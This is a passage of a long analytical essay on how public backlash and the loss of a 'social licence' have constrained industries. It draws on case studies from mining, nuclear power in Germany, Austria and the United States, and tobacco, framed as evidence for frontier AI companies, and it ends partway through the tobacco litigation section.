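# Social licence and public backlash as a constraint on frontier AI companies: the evidence from nuclear power, tobacco, GM crops, social media and AI itself

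## What a social licence is, and how hostility becomes a constraint

A social licence is the continuing acceptance of a company's activity by the people it affects. It differs from a legal permit, which a public authority grants in writing under a fixed procedure. A mine may hold every permit the law requires and still find villagers blocking its only road. *A social license for nuclear technologies* (Hoedl, 2019) points out that, because a social licence is unwritten, companies often notice it only when they lose it or find they never had it. The full phrase, "social licence to operate", became common in mining in the 2000s, and writers have since applied it to wind farms, medical research, genetic engineering, nuclear power and artificial intelligence.

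Social licence has become a question for AI because of a backlash, which is a broad and fairly rapid turn of public feeling against an industry, visible in polls, protests, votes or boycotts. Its main targets are the frontier AI companies, or AI labs, which train the most capable general AI models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and a few others). People can be very angry with an industry without changing anything it does, so a backlash does not necessarily constrain the companies it targets. Most of the evidence on when it does comes from older industries.

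### The term and the scale

Most accounts trace the phrase to Jim Cooney, an executive at the Canadian mining company Placer Dome, who used it at a World Bank meeting in March 1997. A year earlier, waste from the company's Marcopper mine in the Philippines had poured into a river and forced villagers from their homes. According to *The Social Licence to Operate*, Cooney had noticed that obeying the law and having the central government's support were no longer enough, because communities near mines, sometimes with help from international campaign groups, could disrupt the work or make it very expensive.

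Cooney did not coin the phrase. Vanclay (2026), in *Questioning the origin of the expression ‘social licence to operate’*, found it in an education thesis of May 1996, a speech by a Shell director that June and remarks by the head of National Australia Bank that August. Each used it as if it were already familiar. The shorter "licence to operate", with the same meaning, appears 14 times in the 1995 final report of a British inquiry into business success by the Royal Society of Arts. Mark Goyder, who ran the inquiry, told Vanclay that he had heard the idea in 1992 from a former managing director of BP, who said it was in use in the extractive industries. So the idea came largely from company people describing a danger to their companies.

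In 2011 Ian Thomson and Robert Boutilier, consultants to the mining industry, turned the metaphor of a social licence into a scale with four levels. At the lowest, a community withholds or withdraws the licence. The higher levels are acceptance, approval and psychological identification, where residents regard the project as partly their own. A company must meet a further condition to reach each one. For acceptance it needs legitimacy, which means keeping to local legal, social and cultural norms. For approval it needs credibility, which means people believe what it tells them, usually after a formal negotiation over who will do what. For identification it needs trust, which means people are willing to risk loss through the company's actions.

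The evidence for the scale is thin. In *Modelling and Measuring the Social License to Operate*, Boutilier and Thomson derived the levels from 15 years of one mine's history, then surveyed stakeholder groups at the same mine. Their first survey sub-scales did not fit a model in which each level builds on the one below, but a revised version did. Vanclay thinks nobody should try to measure a social licence at all.

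The lowest boundary is still useful because it separates people who obstruct a project from people who tolerate it. Residents who dislike a mine and expect nothing good from it still accept it, in this sense, if they leave it alone. A poll that finds widespread dislike therefore does not show that the public has withdrawn its acceptance. Vanclay argues that open protest shows a licence is missing, but that the absence of protest does not prove anyone has granted one.

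### Objections, and the reply from costs

No authority issues a social licence or can inspect it. In *Lessons Learned from Measuring and Monitoring the Social License to Operate*, Thomson (2013) advises mining companies that they cannot get one by applying to a ministry or paying a fee. The Montreal Economic Institute, a free-market think tank, sees this as a defect, complaining in *The Three Pitfalls of Social Licence* that developers do not know how to obtain the licence, who grants it, or whether someone can reopen the question later. *Can I see your social license please?*, in *Policy Quarterly*, proposes retiring the term because it has no agreed definition and its meaning keeps changing as it spreads to new fields.

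Owen and Kemp (2013), in *Social licence and mining*, make the more damaging criticism that social licence is the industry's response to opposition, a way to keep mining viable when companies felt that their survival was at stake. A company that thinks this way concentrates on the risk that a community poses to it, and has much less reason to ask what the community wants from the mine or how to restore the confidence of people it has already harmed. The term then becomes a tool for managing opponents. Opponents now use it too. Cooney (2017), in *Reflections on the 20th anniversary of the term 'social licence'*, remarks that they assert the need for a social licence as an inviolable principle. Companies and their opponents can each declare that a licence exists or has lapsed, but neither can prove it.

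Researchers can count what companies lose when they lack acceptance without first settling the definition of a social licence. Franks, Davis and colleagues (2014) did this for mining, oil and gas in *Conflict translates environmental and social risk into business costs*. They held 45 confidential interviews, mainly with people in the companies but also with lawyers, financiers and researchers. They also analysed 50 mining projects where conflict with the local community had persisted or escalated, surveyed 97 informed people, and conducted a field study (n = 39) in Peru.

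Interviewees named delay as the most frequent cost. Several described large mines, with capital spending of $3 billion to $5 billion, that lost roughly $20 million in net present value (the value today of a project's future income minus its costs) for every week of delayed production. Franks and colleagues found support for this figure in the public accounts of a Latin American mine, where a nine-month delay during construction in 2010 added $750 million to the project's cost, also about $20 million a week. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because extra project costs and lost present value are different quantities. A day's delay to early exploration cost only about $10,000, while a conflict that shut down a few power lines halted an entire operation at a cost of $750,000 a day.

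The interviewees thought the greatest losses came from projects that companies had to give up. The developers of the Esquel project in Argentina wrote down $379 million in 2006 and left $1.33 billion of projected reserves in the ground. Of all the losses, companies most often overlooked management time. In some cases assets that brought in a tenth of a company's income or less took up more than 80% of senior managers' time.

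Of the 50 projects, 25 involved a blockade, 21 involved a death, and 15 were suspended or abandoned. The team chose cases of serious conflict that had enough published material or that its members knew from fieldwork, so these figures are not rates for mining in general. Conflicts that led to suspension or abandonment were disproportionately common at the feasibility and construction stages, when the company has sunk less capital and can still change the design cheaply. Once a mine earns revenue, the company and often the government have income to protect.

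Franks and colleagues say that they set out to identify relationships rather than test them, and there are reasons to be cautious about the cost figures. Many come from unnamed staff at unnamed projects, and some of those staff wanted such numbers because they would raise the standing of community-relations work inside the company. The figure of $20 million a week is believable as an order of magnitude for a very large mine, but it is not evidence of how often hostility stops one.

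### What a year's delay does to a project

A hypothetical project shows the arithmetic behind these figures. A company spends $4 billion on a site today. Starting a year later, the site earns $800 million a year for 20 years, and the company discounts future money at 10% a year. The income is worth 800 × (1 − 1.1⁻²⁰) / 0.1, or about $6,811 million today, so the net present value is about $2,811 million. The effect of a one-year delay depends on when it occurs.

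| Illustrative case | Net present value ($m) | Loss ($m) |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | 2,811 | – |
| Delay before the company spends anything | 2,555 | 256 |
| Delay after it has spent the $4 billion | 2,192 | 619 |
| The same, with an end date that does not move, so that one year's income disappears | 2,084 | 727 |

A late delay costs more than twice as much as an early one, because the company has already spent the money and is earning nothing from it. The loss of $619 million comes to about $12 million a week. Idle contractors, interest payments or a more profitable mine could raise this to the level the interviewees reported. The last row matters for any business whose equipment ages or whose lead over rivals is short, because such a business cannot recover the lost year at the end.

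Opponents have the best chance of stopping a project early, when delay costs the company least. Late in the project they can do more financial damage, but the company also has more reason to fight. Even in the worst row, a one-year delay leaves a site that is well worth finishing. With these numbers, a company would refuse to build only if it expected a delay after construction of more than about five and a half years. Delay on its own mostly makes projects less profitable. It stops projects that were already marginal, or whose owners see no end to the dispute.

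### Six channels

Outside mining, public hostility may harm companies much less. Boersma, in *Organizational legitimacy and legitimizing myths*, observes that Volkswagen's sales and share price rebounded after its misconduct, and judges that threats to companies' social licence seem to have had a limited effect. An angry motorist can only buy another make of car, which does less damage than villagers closing the only road to a mine. Hostility constrains a company when it reaches a chokepoint, which is something the company cannot do without and opponents can withhold or delay.

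Public hostility can constrain a company through six channels: permits, customers, staff, investors, courts, and elections and law. Residents who object to a site press officials to refuse its permits, delay them or attach conditions. Customers buy from someone else, or shops drop a product because they expect their customers to object. Staff refuse certain work, resign or never apply, which hurts most where their skills are scarce. Investors sell their shares or ask for a higher return to cover the risk. Courts award damages, or halt a project while they hear a challenge. Voters punish politicians who protect an unpopular industry, and legislators who fear this pass taxes, restrictions or bans.

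Businesspeople knew most of this list before the term became popular. Goyder's 1993 description of the licence, which Vanclay reprints, covered customers, current and potential employees, the community, government and providers of capital. In 1996 Simon de Bree, president of the European Chemical Industry Council, complained that the industry's poor image made it hard to find land, obtain permits and use new technologies, and made governments more willing to tax it.

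The channels often work together. At Lanjigarh in Orissa, India, a subsidiary of Vedanta Resources planned a bauxite mine to feed a $1 billion refinery. After long protests over indigenous rights, land and the environment, the Indian government revoked the mine's environmental permits in 2010, and Vedanta's shares fell by around 10%. In 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that the mine could go ahead only if the area's village councils agreed, and all 12 refused. According to Franks and colleagues, the villagers' anger mattered because a ministry and then a court gave them a decision to make.

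Boutilier argues in *How inter-sectoral power relations condition the meaning of the social licence* that whether a company needs a social licence depends on who holds power. Where government dominates, as in a dictatorship, the threat of force makes local support unnecessary. Where business dominates, companies can in effect grant themselves the licence. Activists have a veto in practice only where civil society is the strongest of the three, and Boutilier gives Canada as a country where civil society routinely stops projects. The same amount of anger can therefore produce very different results in different places.

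The term came to be applied to AI mainly through data centres, the large computing sites that train and run AI models. As residents began to oppose them, *Why AI and data centre growth risks stalling without a social licence*, by Oleszczuk and Greene-Dewasmes of the World Economic Forum, called public acceptance a prerequisite for further growth. It quoted Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, who said that the industry must "earn the social permission to consume energy". *AI backlash is brewing* (2026), from the Institute for Human Rights and Business, then extended the idea to AI companies. It treats anger over data centres and unease about a handful of firms controlling advanced models as two results of one failure of governance, and describes AI as an industry whose "social license is still being negotiated". The extension is not straightforward, because a data centre has neighbours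 and needs permits, much as a mine does, while the people an AI model affects live all over the world and most of them have no approval to withhold.

### Telling pressure from other causes

Evidence that public hostility constrained an industry has to show what changed, by how much, how soon, and whether it would have happened anyway. The last is the hardest to establish, because protest usually coincides with other problems. Goldman Sachs found in 2008 that major oil companies were taking nearly twice as long to bring projects into production as they had a decade earlier. Social conflict was one reason, but Franks and colleagues note that the projects had also become larger, more remote and technically harder, and that input prices contributed. The effect of protest on nuclear power is similarly hard to isolate, because accidents and high costs affected the same plants.

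The counterfactual influence of public pressure is how much more likely it made an outcome. Suppose a plant had a 40% chance of being cancelled because of cost alone, and protest raised this to 60%. Protest then contributed 20 percentage points, regardless of what campaigners claim after a cancellation. Nobody observes these probabilities directly. The available substitutes are comparisons with similar projects that met no opposition, the order in which events happened, and the plans a company had made before the pressure began.

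Estimates of savings have the same problem. A World Resources Institute study, cited in Carnegie Council's *Corporate Social License and Community Consent*, found that Shell may have saved as much as $72 million by seeking local consent for a project in the Philippines and so avoiding delays. The figure depends on a guess about the conflict Shell would otherwise have faced.

Influence can also be hard to see because a company gives way early. Hoedl describes pulp mills that used to design an expansion, apply for permits and then present the result to their neighbours, who challenged the permits in court. When the mills began consulting residents first, they learned that many complaints concerned smell and visible steam rather than health. Engineers changed the designs accordingly, legal challenges fell sharply, and the mills built their expansions faster.

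## Nuclear power: protest, accidents and cost

In the 1960s all political parties backed nuclear power, according to Kolb's *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements*, a comparison of 18 industrial democracies. By the mid-1970s governments and utilities had plans for hundreds of reactors. They later cancelled many of them, after mass protests, lawsuits, a partial meltdown in Pennsylvania and a steep rise in building costs. Anti-nuclear campaigners and supporters of nuclear power have both often attributed the cancellations to the campaigns. Opponents have more ways to obstruct a reactor than most products, because it needs a site and several permits, takes years to build and earns nothing until it runs.

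### Wyhl and Zwentendorf

On 18 February 1975 about 300 people, most of them middle-aged farmers and winegrowers, walked onto a building site near the village of Wyhl in south-west Germany, where work on a reactor had just begun, and stopped every machine within an hour. Milder (2013) explains in *The New Watch on the Rhine* that they feared for their vineyards as well as about radiation, and resented officials who limited public debate. They also had experience, because opponents of reactors along the upper Rhine had been demonstrating for four years and had already occupied a reactor site in Switzerland for a week and the site of a lead works in Alsace. Police cleared the Wyhl site after a few days, but several thousand people took it back and held it for most of the year.

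A lawsuit ran alongside the occupation. Under German law, a challenge to a plant's permit suspended construction unless the licensing authority declared that the work had to continue in the public interest. The authority had done this at Wyhl, arguing that electricity would otherwise run short. In March 1975, Kolb reports, an administrative court in Freiburg found this argument unconvincing and overturned the declaration. The occupation ended after the government promised in early 1976 to leave the site alone until the court proceedings were over. In March 1977 the court banned construction because of defects in the design rather than public opposition, according to the Global Nonviolent Action Database. A higher court cleared the plant in 1982, but the expected shortage had not arrived. The state's premier said in 1983 that the region could do without the plant for another ten years, and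 the utility never built it.

Public hostility affected the company at Wyhl through permits and courts. Opponents never won a final judgment against the plant, but they delayed it for seven years, during which the case for building it weakened. Visitors who tried to copy the occupation elsewhere lacked the years of local alliance-building behind it, and the police had also learned from Wyhl. At Brokdorf and Grohnde in northern Germany, attempted occupations turned into pitched battles.

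Opponents of nuclear power in Austria won through a referendum. By the autumn of 1978 the country's first nuclear plant, at Zwentendorf on the Danube, was complete, and helicopters had flown in the fuel over protesters. Bruno Kreisky, the Social Democratic chancellor, wanted parliament to approve the start-up with the votes of the conservative People's Party, so that his own party would not be solely responsible for the decision. When this failed, he called a referendum, which he had previously resisted. According to *1974–1978*, an account by Austria's museum of contemporary history (hdgö), he then hinted that he might resign if he lost. This gave conservatives who did not oppose nuclear power a reason to vote against it.

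On 5 November, 1,606,308 people voted against the plant and 1,576,839 for it, according to *The year 1978*, a history on the plant's website. If about 15,000 of the 3.2 million voters had changed sides, Zwentendorf would have opened. Kolb calls the result "sort of an accident" and thinks the movement would have lost if most conservative leaders had not argued for a no vote. The movement helped make the question so awkward that Kreisky preferred a referendum to deciding himself, but party rivalry probably accounted for the narrow margin against the plant.

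Parliament banned nuclear power that December. The owners maintained the idle plant until 1985, when they agreed to wind up the company. The total cost was 14 billion schillings, or about €1 billion. In *Die Ablehnung der Kernenergie in Österreich*, Bayer examined the parliamentary debates from 1978 to 1986 and found that the controversy continued until the Chernobyl reactor exploded. He attributes Austria's later consensus against nuclear power more to the parties than to the movement or the voters.

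### Seabrook, Three Mile Island and Shoreham

The best-known American protest was at Seabrook, on the New Hampshire coast, where the state's main electricity company planned two reactors. About 2,000 supporters of the Clamshell Alliance, a group committed to non-violence, occupied the site on 30 April 1977. Police arrested 1,414 of them, and construction continued.

A dispute about electricity bills did the company much more harm. The company had begun charging customers for the plant while still building it, and in the 1978 election the surcharge helped defeat the governor who defended it. The legislature banned such charges in 1979, so the company had to raise the money from lenders and shareholders while interest rates were very high. It dropped the second reactor and went bankrupt in January 1988. The first reactor still entered commercial service in 1990, at a cost of more than $6 billion.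 An early estimate for both reactors had been under $1 billion.

The accident at Three Mile Island was a trigger event, meaning that policy shifted quickly after it. On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at one of the two reactors at the site, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. Little radiation escaped, but more than 100,000 people left the area. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal body that licenses reactors, issued no new operating licences for about a year. In 1980 it adopted a rule that a plant could run at full power only with an adequate emergency plan for the surrounding ten miles. State and local governments normally write such plans, so the rule gave them a way to keep a plant from running at full power.

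The Long Island Lighting Company announced its plant at Shoreham, on Long Island, east of New York City, in the 1960s, with an estimated cost of less than $100 million. In 1983, with the plant nearly complete, the Suffolk County legislature decided that people could not evacuate the area safely and refused to take part in an evacuation plan. Mario Cuomo, the governor of New York, supported the county. The company finished the plant, tested it at low power and proposed to run an evacuation with its own employees. In 1989 it gave up and agreed to sell Shoreham to the state for one dollar, in return for higher electricity rates. The plant had cost about $5.5 billion, most of which customers repaid through their bills, and it never entered commercial service.

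Michael Dukakis, the governor of Massachusetts, made the same refusal over Seabrook in 1986, because part of its ten-mile zone lay in his state. The NRC responded in 1987 with a rule that let it approve a plan written by a utility, and it licensed Seabrook in 1990. It also granted Shoreham a full-power licence in April 1989, two months after the company had agreed to close the plant. The refusals therefore delayed both plants but could not legally stop either. The most likely reason for the different outcomes is that New York set the Long Island company's rates and could pay it to leave, while Massachusetts had no such power over Seabrook's main owner.

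### Similar movements, different states

Kitschelt (1986), in *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest*, asked why similar anti-nuclear movements had such different results in France, Sweden, the United States and West Germany. He looked for the answer in how open and how strong each state was. A state is open when new demands can easily enter its politics, for instance because it has many parties or a legislature independent of the government. It is strong when it can carry out its decisions, which is easier with a centralised administration, government control over the economy and courts that depend on the executive. Honda (1997), in *Political Process Approach*, summarises what Kitschelt expected in each case.

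| Country | Open to new demands | Able to impose policy | Expected tactics | Expected change in policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Yes | Yes | Working through parties and official procedures | Much |
| United States | Yes | No | Working through parties and official procedures | Little |
| France | No | Yes | Confrontation | Little |
| West Germany | No | No | Confrontation | Little |

"Little" in the last column covers two different situations. The French state could ignore its opponents and build reactors. American and West German opponents could not win a new energy policy either, but they could obstruct the existing one because neither government could force its programme past every court, regulator and regional authority.

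France's anti-nuclear movement was among the strongest anywhere, but it achieved little. It opposed a huge reactor programme that the government announced in 1974, after the oil crisis. In July 1977, between 40,000 and 60,000 people marched on the fast-breeder reactor at Creys-Malville. The march ended in violence, and the movement never fully recovered. Opponents also sued over more than 14 planned plants between 1975 and 1981, but the courts dismissed or ruled against them in nearly every case. France had no atomic energy law that set out safety principles, so judges could examine only whether officials had followed the procedure. A German law of 1976, by contrast, required every precaution that science and technology allowed. This wording was so vague that it left judges to decide what was safe, and in 1977 they halted construction at four plants.

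Critics have found the scheme too static. As Honda notes, it cannot explain why a movement grows, shrinks or changes tactics while the constitution stays the same. Kitschelt warned against exaggerating the role of the courts, noting that no appeals court in West Germany or the United States had permanently revoked a reactor's licence. He also considered the rival explanation that governments protect nuclear power most where they lack a strong domestic energy industry. This fits France and the United States, but West Germany and Sweden also had weak energy industries, and both retreated.

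Kolb tested similar ideas on the larger group of 18 countries, for the years before Chernobyl. For each country he calculated the share of planned reactors that were never built, or that closed early for reasons other than technical or economic failure. The strength of the protest movement had no significant correlation with this share. Disagreement among political parties had the strongest correlation, followed by public opinion. Openness mattered only after he removed Denmark, Ireland, Luxembourg and Norway, where opposition appeared before any nuclear construction and the governments never started building. Kolb's explanation is that these governments had spent little and could avoid a fight without losing much. This matches the pattern in mining, where communities most often stop projects before the company has invested its money.

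The two studies classify the same countries differently because Kolb's index of openness includes federalism and judicial review, which Kitschelt treats as signs of a weak state. Kitschelt calls West Germany closed and Sweden open, while Kolb ranks West Germany among the most open of his countries and Sweden as relatively closed. Both studies are consistent with the view that opponents did better where they found many places to obstruct a decision. But an analyst who can choose the definition of openness after seeing the results has considerable freedom to make it fit them, and 18 countries are too few to settle the matter.

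Another problem with Kolb's measure is that it counts a planned reactor that a utility abandoned because it needed less electricity in the same way as one that protesters blocked. His figures therefore show where nuclear programmes shrank, but not how much of the shrinkage the movement caused. Kolb also worked at a German foundation that supports protest movements, which is a reason to look for evidence from people with other loyalties.

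### The fall in American orders

The timing of reactor orders suggests that neither protest nor the Three Mile Island accident ended the American nuclear programme. Utilities in the United States ordered about 40 reactors in 1973, 28 in 1974, four in 1975 and two in 1978, according to the Energy Information Administration, the government's energy statistics agency. Orders collapsed in 1975, two years before the mass arrests of protesters at Seabrook and four years before the accident. Utilities later cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. Electricity use had been doubling about every ten years, but it grew much more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis, so utilities found that they had ordered more plants than they needed when borrowing was becoming expensive.

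*The origins of the protest movement against nuclear power* (2001) goes further and reverses the usual explanation, arguing that the industry's troubles led to the protests. In its account, changes in financial and energy markets threatened the industry in the early 1970s, and its political allies rallied to defend it. Their defence made the industry's privileged position visible and gave people a target, and the protest movement followed.

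Opponents still had some influence, because some of them had gone to court before the marches began. In 1971 a lawsuit over the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland forced the Atomic Energy Commission, the predecessor of the NRC, to examine the environmental effects of each reactor, and licensing almost stopped for more than a year. But utilities went on to order a record number of reactors in 1973, so the lawsuit cannot have deterred them much. Protest probably had a small effect on how many reactors American companies ordered, and a larger one on whether particular plants, such as Shoreham, ever ran.

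Three Mile Island mainly affected reactors already under construction. Companies had almost stopped ordering new ones by 1975, four years before the accident, and they still completed about 50 after it. Nordhaus writes in *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*, published by the Breakthrough Institute, a Californian research group that favours nuclear power, that delays grew dramatically after the accident and costs soared at the plants then being built, about a third of the American fleet. He concludes that the United States stopped building nuclear plants as a result, but the order figures do not support this.

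### What made reactors expensive

If utilities gave up mainly because of cost, it matters why reactors became so expensive. In *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016) collected figures for 349 reactors in seven countries. They used the overnight cost, which excludes interest paid during construction. In the United States, reactors begun in 1967 cost roughly $600 to $900 per kilowatt of capacity in 2010 dollars. Among those begun over the next five years and finished before Three Mile Island, the cost rose by about 23% a year. Most of the reactors finished after the accident cost between $3,000 and $6,000 per kilowatt, and the most expensive cost about $11,000. Costs rose much more slowly in France and fell in South Korea, so Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus argue that rising costs are not inherent to the technology.

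Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, object that overnight costs leave out interest, and that the study used data selectively and ignored known problems with the French figures. Leaving out interest matters a great deal here because it is one of the main ways delay costs money. Suppose a plant has an overnight cost of $2 billion and its owner borrows at 10% a year. If the owner spends the money evenly over six years, the debt on completion is about $2.6 billion. If the same spending is spread over 12 years, the debt is about $3.6 billion. If the owner spends everything in six years and then waits six more for a licence, as could happen after a lawsuit or a dispute over evacuation, the debt grows to about $4.6 billion. The overnight cost is $2 billion in all three cases, so a study that uses it will miss much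 of the damage that opponents can do.

Opposition can also raise the overnight cost. Kolb describes how German licensing authorities tried to make their permits "court-proof" by considering every safety objection that a judge might later accept, so approvals took longer and longer. Stricter requirements in the 1970s doubled the materials, equipment and labour a reactor needed per unit of capacity, and tripled the design work. A 1981 German study estimated that nuclear electricity cost 14.7 pfennigs per kilowatt-hour, and would have cost 6.1 without court-ordered delays and changes in safety requirements. Delays also gave utilities time to see that demand was growing more slowly than forecast, and they cancelled plants that they might otherwise have finished and then regretted.

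The German estimate is an upper limit on what protest did to prices, because regulators also had other reasons to change the rules. In 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama accidentally set fire to electrical cables with a candle he was using to look for air leaks. The fire disabled safety equipment, which gave regulators reason to write new fire rules regardless of protest. Three Mile Island exposed failures in training and instruments. Regulators would have adopted some of the stricter standards without an anti-nuclear movement, though perhaps later and in a weaker form.

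Much of the increase had little to do with safety rules, whatever their origin. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) broke down American costs over five decades. "Soft" costs outside the reactor hardware, such as the supervision of workers, made up more than half of the rise between 1976 and 1987. The cost of the containment building, the thick shell around the reactor, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety regulations explained only part of this. Labour productivity at recent plants was up to 13 times lower than the industry had expected. Later plants of a given design tended to cost more than the first, although experience should have made them cheaper.

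Two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, which started up in 2023 and 2024, offer a rough comparison. They met little organised resistance by the standards of the 1970s, and state law let the owner charge customers during construction, which New Hampshire had forbidden. The reactors still finished about seven years late and cost more than $30 billion, against an original estimate of about $14 billion. A defender of the nuclear industry could reply that Vogtle inherited rules written when hostility to nuclear power was greater, and that the United States had since lost its experienced builders.

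Nobody has managed to divide the blame between protest and cost. Opposition lengthened construction and made the plants more expensive, and people with no strong views on radiation then became opponents because they did not want to pay for Seabrook or Shoreham. The evidence does support the more modest conclusion that protest did the most harm to nuclear projects that were already in financial trouble.

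### Germany's exit

Cost explains much less of what happened in Germany after 2000. The German anti-nuclear movement had helped create the Green party, which entered the national parliament in 1983. The Social Democrats, who had led the government during much of the reactor programme, turned against nuclear power after Chernobyl. The two parties formed a government in 1998 and agreed a phase-out with the utilities in June 2000. The resulting law, in force from 2002, banned new reactors and limited how much more electricity each existing one could generate, based on an operating life of about 32 years. The ban on new reactors changed little in practice, because no German utility had begun building one since 1982.

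Angela Merkel's centre-right government extended the reactors' lives by an average of 12 years in autumn 2010. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. Within days Merkel ordered Germany's seven oldest reactors to shut for three months. On 27 March the Greens won enough votes to lead the government of Baden-Württemberg, the state where Wyhl lies, which Merkel's party had governed since 1953. At the end of June parliament voted 513 to 79 to close eight reactors at once and the other nine by the end of 2022. A gas shortage after Russia's invasion of Ukraine postponed the last three closures to 15 April 2023.

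These were working plants that their owners had long since paid for and wanted to keep running. The utilities went to court over the closures, and in 2021 the government agreed to pay them about €2.4 billion. Fukushima had not made German reactors any more dangerous, and Britain and France kept their nuclear programmes after the same accident. Germany differed in having a party ready to gain from the issue and an exit law that Merkel had only just weakened, both of which owed a good deal to the movement that began at places like Wyhl. The reactors would probably have run into the 2030s if Fukushima had not happened, but Merkel would have had much less reason to reverse herself after the accident without that movement. Germany is the strongest evidence in this section that organised hostility can close a profitable business, although the closures took more than 35 years and two accidents in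 other countries.

### The return of support

By the time the last German reactors closed, most Germans wanted to keep them. In a survey for the broadcaster ARD that month, 59% called the closure wrong and 34% called it right. American opinion has also shifted towards nuclear power. Gallup found 61% in favour of nuclear energy in 2025, up from a low of 44% in 2016. The Pew Research Center, which asks specifically about building more plants, found 59% in favour in 2025, up from 43% in 2020.

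Governments have also shifted towards nuclear power. In May 2025 Belgium's parliament repealed the country's 2003 phase-out law, and Donald Trump signed orders that set a goal of quadrupling American nuclear capacity by 2050 and required the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months. In August 2025 the NRC cleared the Palisades plant in Michigan, which had closed in 2022, to return to operation. In early 2026 the owner of Fukushima Daiichi restarted a reactor for the first time since the disaster, at its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant in Japan. The restart still needed the consent of the local governor, who agreed to it.

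Technology companies became important customers for nuclear power because they want steady electricity for the data centres that run AI. In September 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy 20 years of electricity from the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which had closed in 2019 because it was losing money. In October 2025 Google made a 25-year agreement to support the reopening of the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa. In January 2026 Meta signed contracts covering existing plants as well as reactors that two younger companies, Oklo and TerraPower, had yet to build. Most of these deals revive or extend plants on sites where people have lived beside a reactor for decades, so they provide little evidence about whether a community with no reactor would accept its first.

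Hoedl, drawing on psychological research, writes that people regain lost trust slowly, if ever. The polls suggest that acceptance can return sooner, perhaps because people can come to want a technology without trusting the companies behind it. Worries about climate change, gas supplies and electricity prices have all given people reasons to want nuclear power. Gallup found 62% of Americans in favour of it as early as 2010, three decades after Three Mile Island, but very little construction followed. Natural gas was becoming cheap by then, and reactors were still expensive.

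When an industry depends on large sites and specialised workers, the effects of losing its social licence can outlast the public hostility that caused them. The owners of Germany's last three reactors have started to dismantle them, and the government that took office in May 2025 has not tried to restart them.

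## Tobacco: an industry that lost public trust and stayed profitable

Opponents of a reactor could occupy its building site or refuse to write its evacuation plan, but opponents of cigarettes had no similar way to block the industry. The factories were already running, almost every shop sold cigarettes, and tens of millions of customers were addicted. Even so, the share of American adults who smoke fell from 42.4% in 1965 to 9.1% in 2025. The 2025 figure is a preliminary estimate from the government's national health survey, with an uncertainty range of 8.6% to 9.7% (Norris, Bottoms-McClain and Adjaye-Gbewonyo 2026, *Early Release of Selected Estimates*). Over the same 60 years, the tobacco companies lost most of their advertising and nearly all of the public's trust, but they still make large profits.

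### The 1964 report and the campaign for smoke-free air

Researchers in Britain and the United States tied smoking to lung cancer in 1950, and *Reader's Digest* reported the link to a mass readership in 1952. In January 1964 a committee advising the Surgeon General, the federal government's chief spokesman on public health, published a report concluding that smoking causes lung cancer. Congress required a warning on every cigarette pack in a 1965 law, and later banned cigarette advertising on television and radio from January 1971.

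The broadcast ban may have helped the companies at first. From 1967 the federal communications regulator required stations that carried cigarette advertisements to give free time to anti-smoking messages. Consumption fell from about 4,280 cigarettes per adult in 1967 to just under 4,000 in 1970. The ban ended both the advertisements and the stations' duty to broadcast anti-smoking messages. By 1973 consumption had risen to about 4,150.

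Non-smokers began to organise against other people's smoke in the early 1970s. Arizona restricted smoking in some public places in 1973, and Minnesota passed a broader law in 1975. The campaign started before there was much proof that second-hand smoke did serious harm. A large Japanese study of smokers' wives did not appear until 1981, and the Surgeon General's report on the subject came out in 1986. Congress banned smoking on short domestic flights in 1988 and on nearly all domestic flights in 1990. California made most indoor workplaces smoke-free in 1995 and extended the rule to bars in 1998. In 2004 Ireland became the first country to ban smoking in all workplaces, including pubs.

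In 1978 a pollster working for the Tobacco Institute, the companies' lobbying body, warned it that the issue of second-hand smoke threatened the industry's survival more than anything before it. Smokers could appeal to personal freedom when they harmed only themselves, but that argument was much weaker once people around them could say the smoke harmed them too.

### Doubt, lobbying and pre-emption

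In December 1953 the heads of the main American tobacco companies met in New York to plan a joint response to studies linking smoking to cancer. The following month they published a statement in more than 400 newspapers that questioned the evidence and promised to pay for research. The research body they set up allowed them to describe the link as unsettled for four decades. Historians call this strategy manufactured doubt. It worked because the companies only had to give smokers a reason to put off quitting and jurors a reason to hesitate, without proving that cigarettes were safe.

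The companies expressed less doubt in private. In July 1963, six months before the Surgeon General's report, the chief lawyer of Brown & Williamson, one of the largest tobacco companies, wrote that nicotine was addictive and that the company was in the business of selling it. The company wrote "Doubt is our product" in a 1969 document describing its strategy.

The companies also had reliable allies in Congress, especially among members from tobacco-growing states, and the 1965 warning law worked partly in their favour. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising, had proposed warnings in advertisements as well as on packs. Congress required them only on packs, barred the FTC from going further for several years, and barred the states from requiring any other health statement on the pack. A second law, passed in 1970, stopped states from regulating cigarette advertising on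 health grounds. This use of national law to block state rules is called pre-emption. It left the industry with a mild national rule and protected it from state rules that could have been stricter. Some AI companies and their political allies have sought a similar federal limit on state AI laws.

Tobacco lobbyists then used the same method against towns. Residents could win a local ban on smoking in restaurants by turning out at council meetings, so the companies asked state legislatures for weak statewide laws that stopped towns from passing stronger ones. Victor Crawford, a former Tobacco Institute lobbyist who was dying of cancer, said in 1995 that the industry could seldom win locally and so lobbied state legislatures instead. These pre-emption laws delayed many local bans. At the end of 2004, 19 states still prevented towns from setting stricter rules for at least some indoor places,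 but the number fell to 12 over the next five years.

### Why smokers lost in court and the states did not

Smokers and their families brought more than 800 claims against the companies in the 40 years to 1994 and collected nothing. A plaintiff had to show that cigarettes had caused that smoker's cancer, and the companies disputed this every time. They also refused to settle, and filed so many motions and took so much testimony that plaintiffs' lawyers ran out of money. When a case reached a jury, the defence argued that the smoker had known the risk and chosen to take it.

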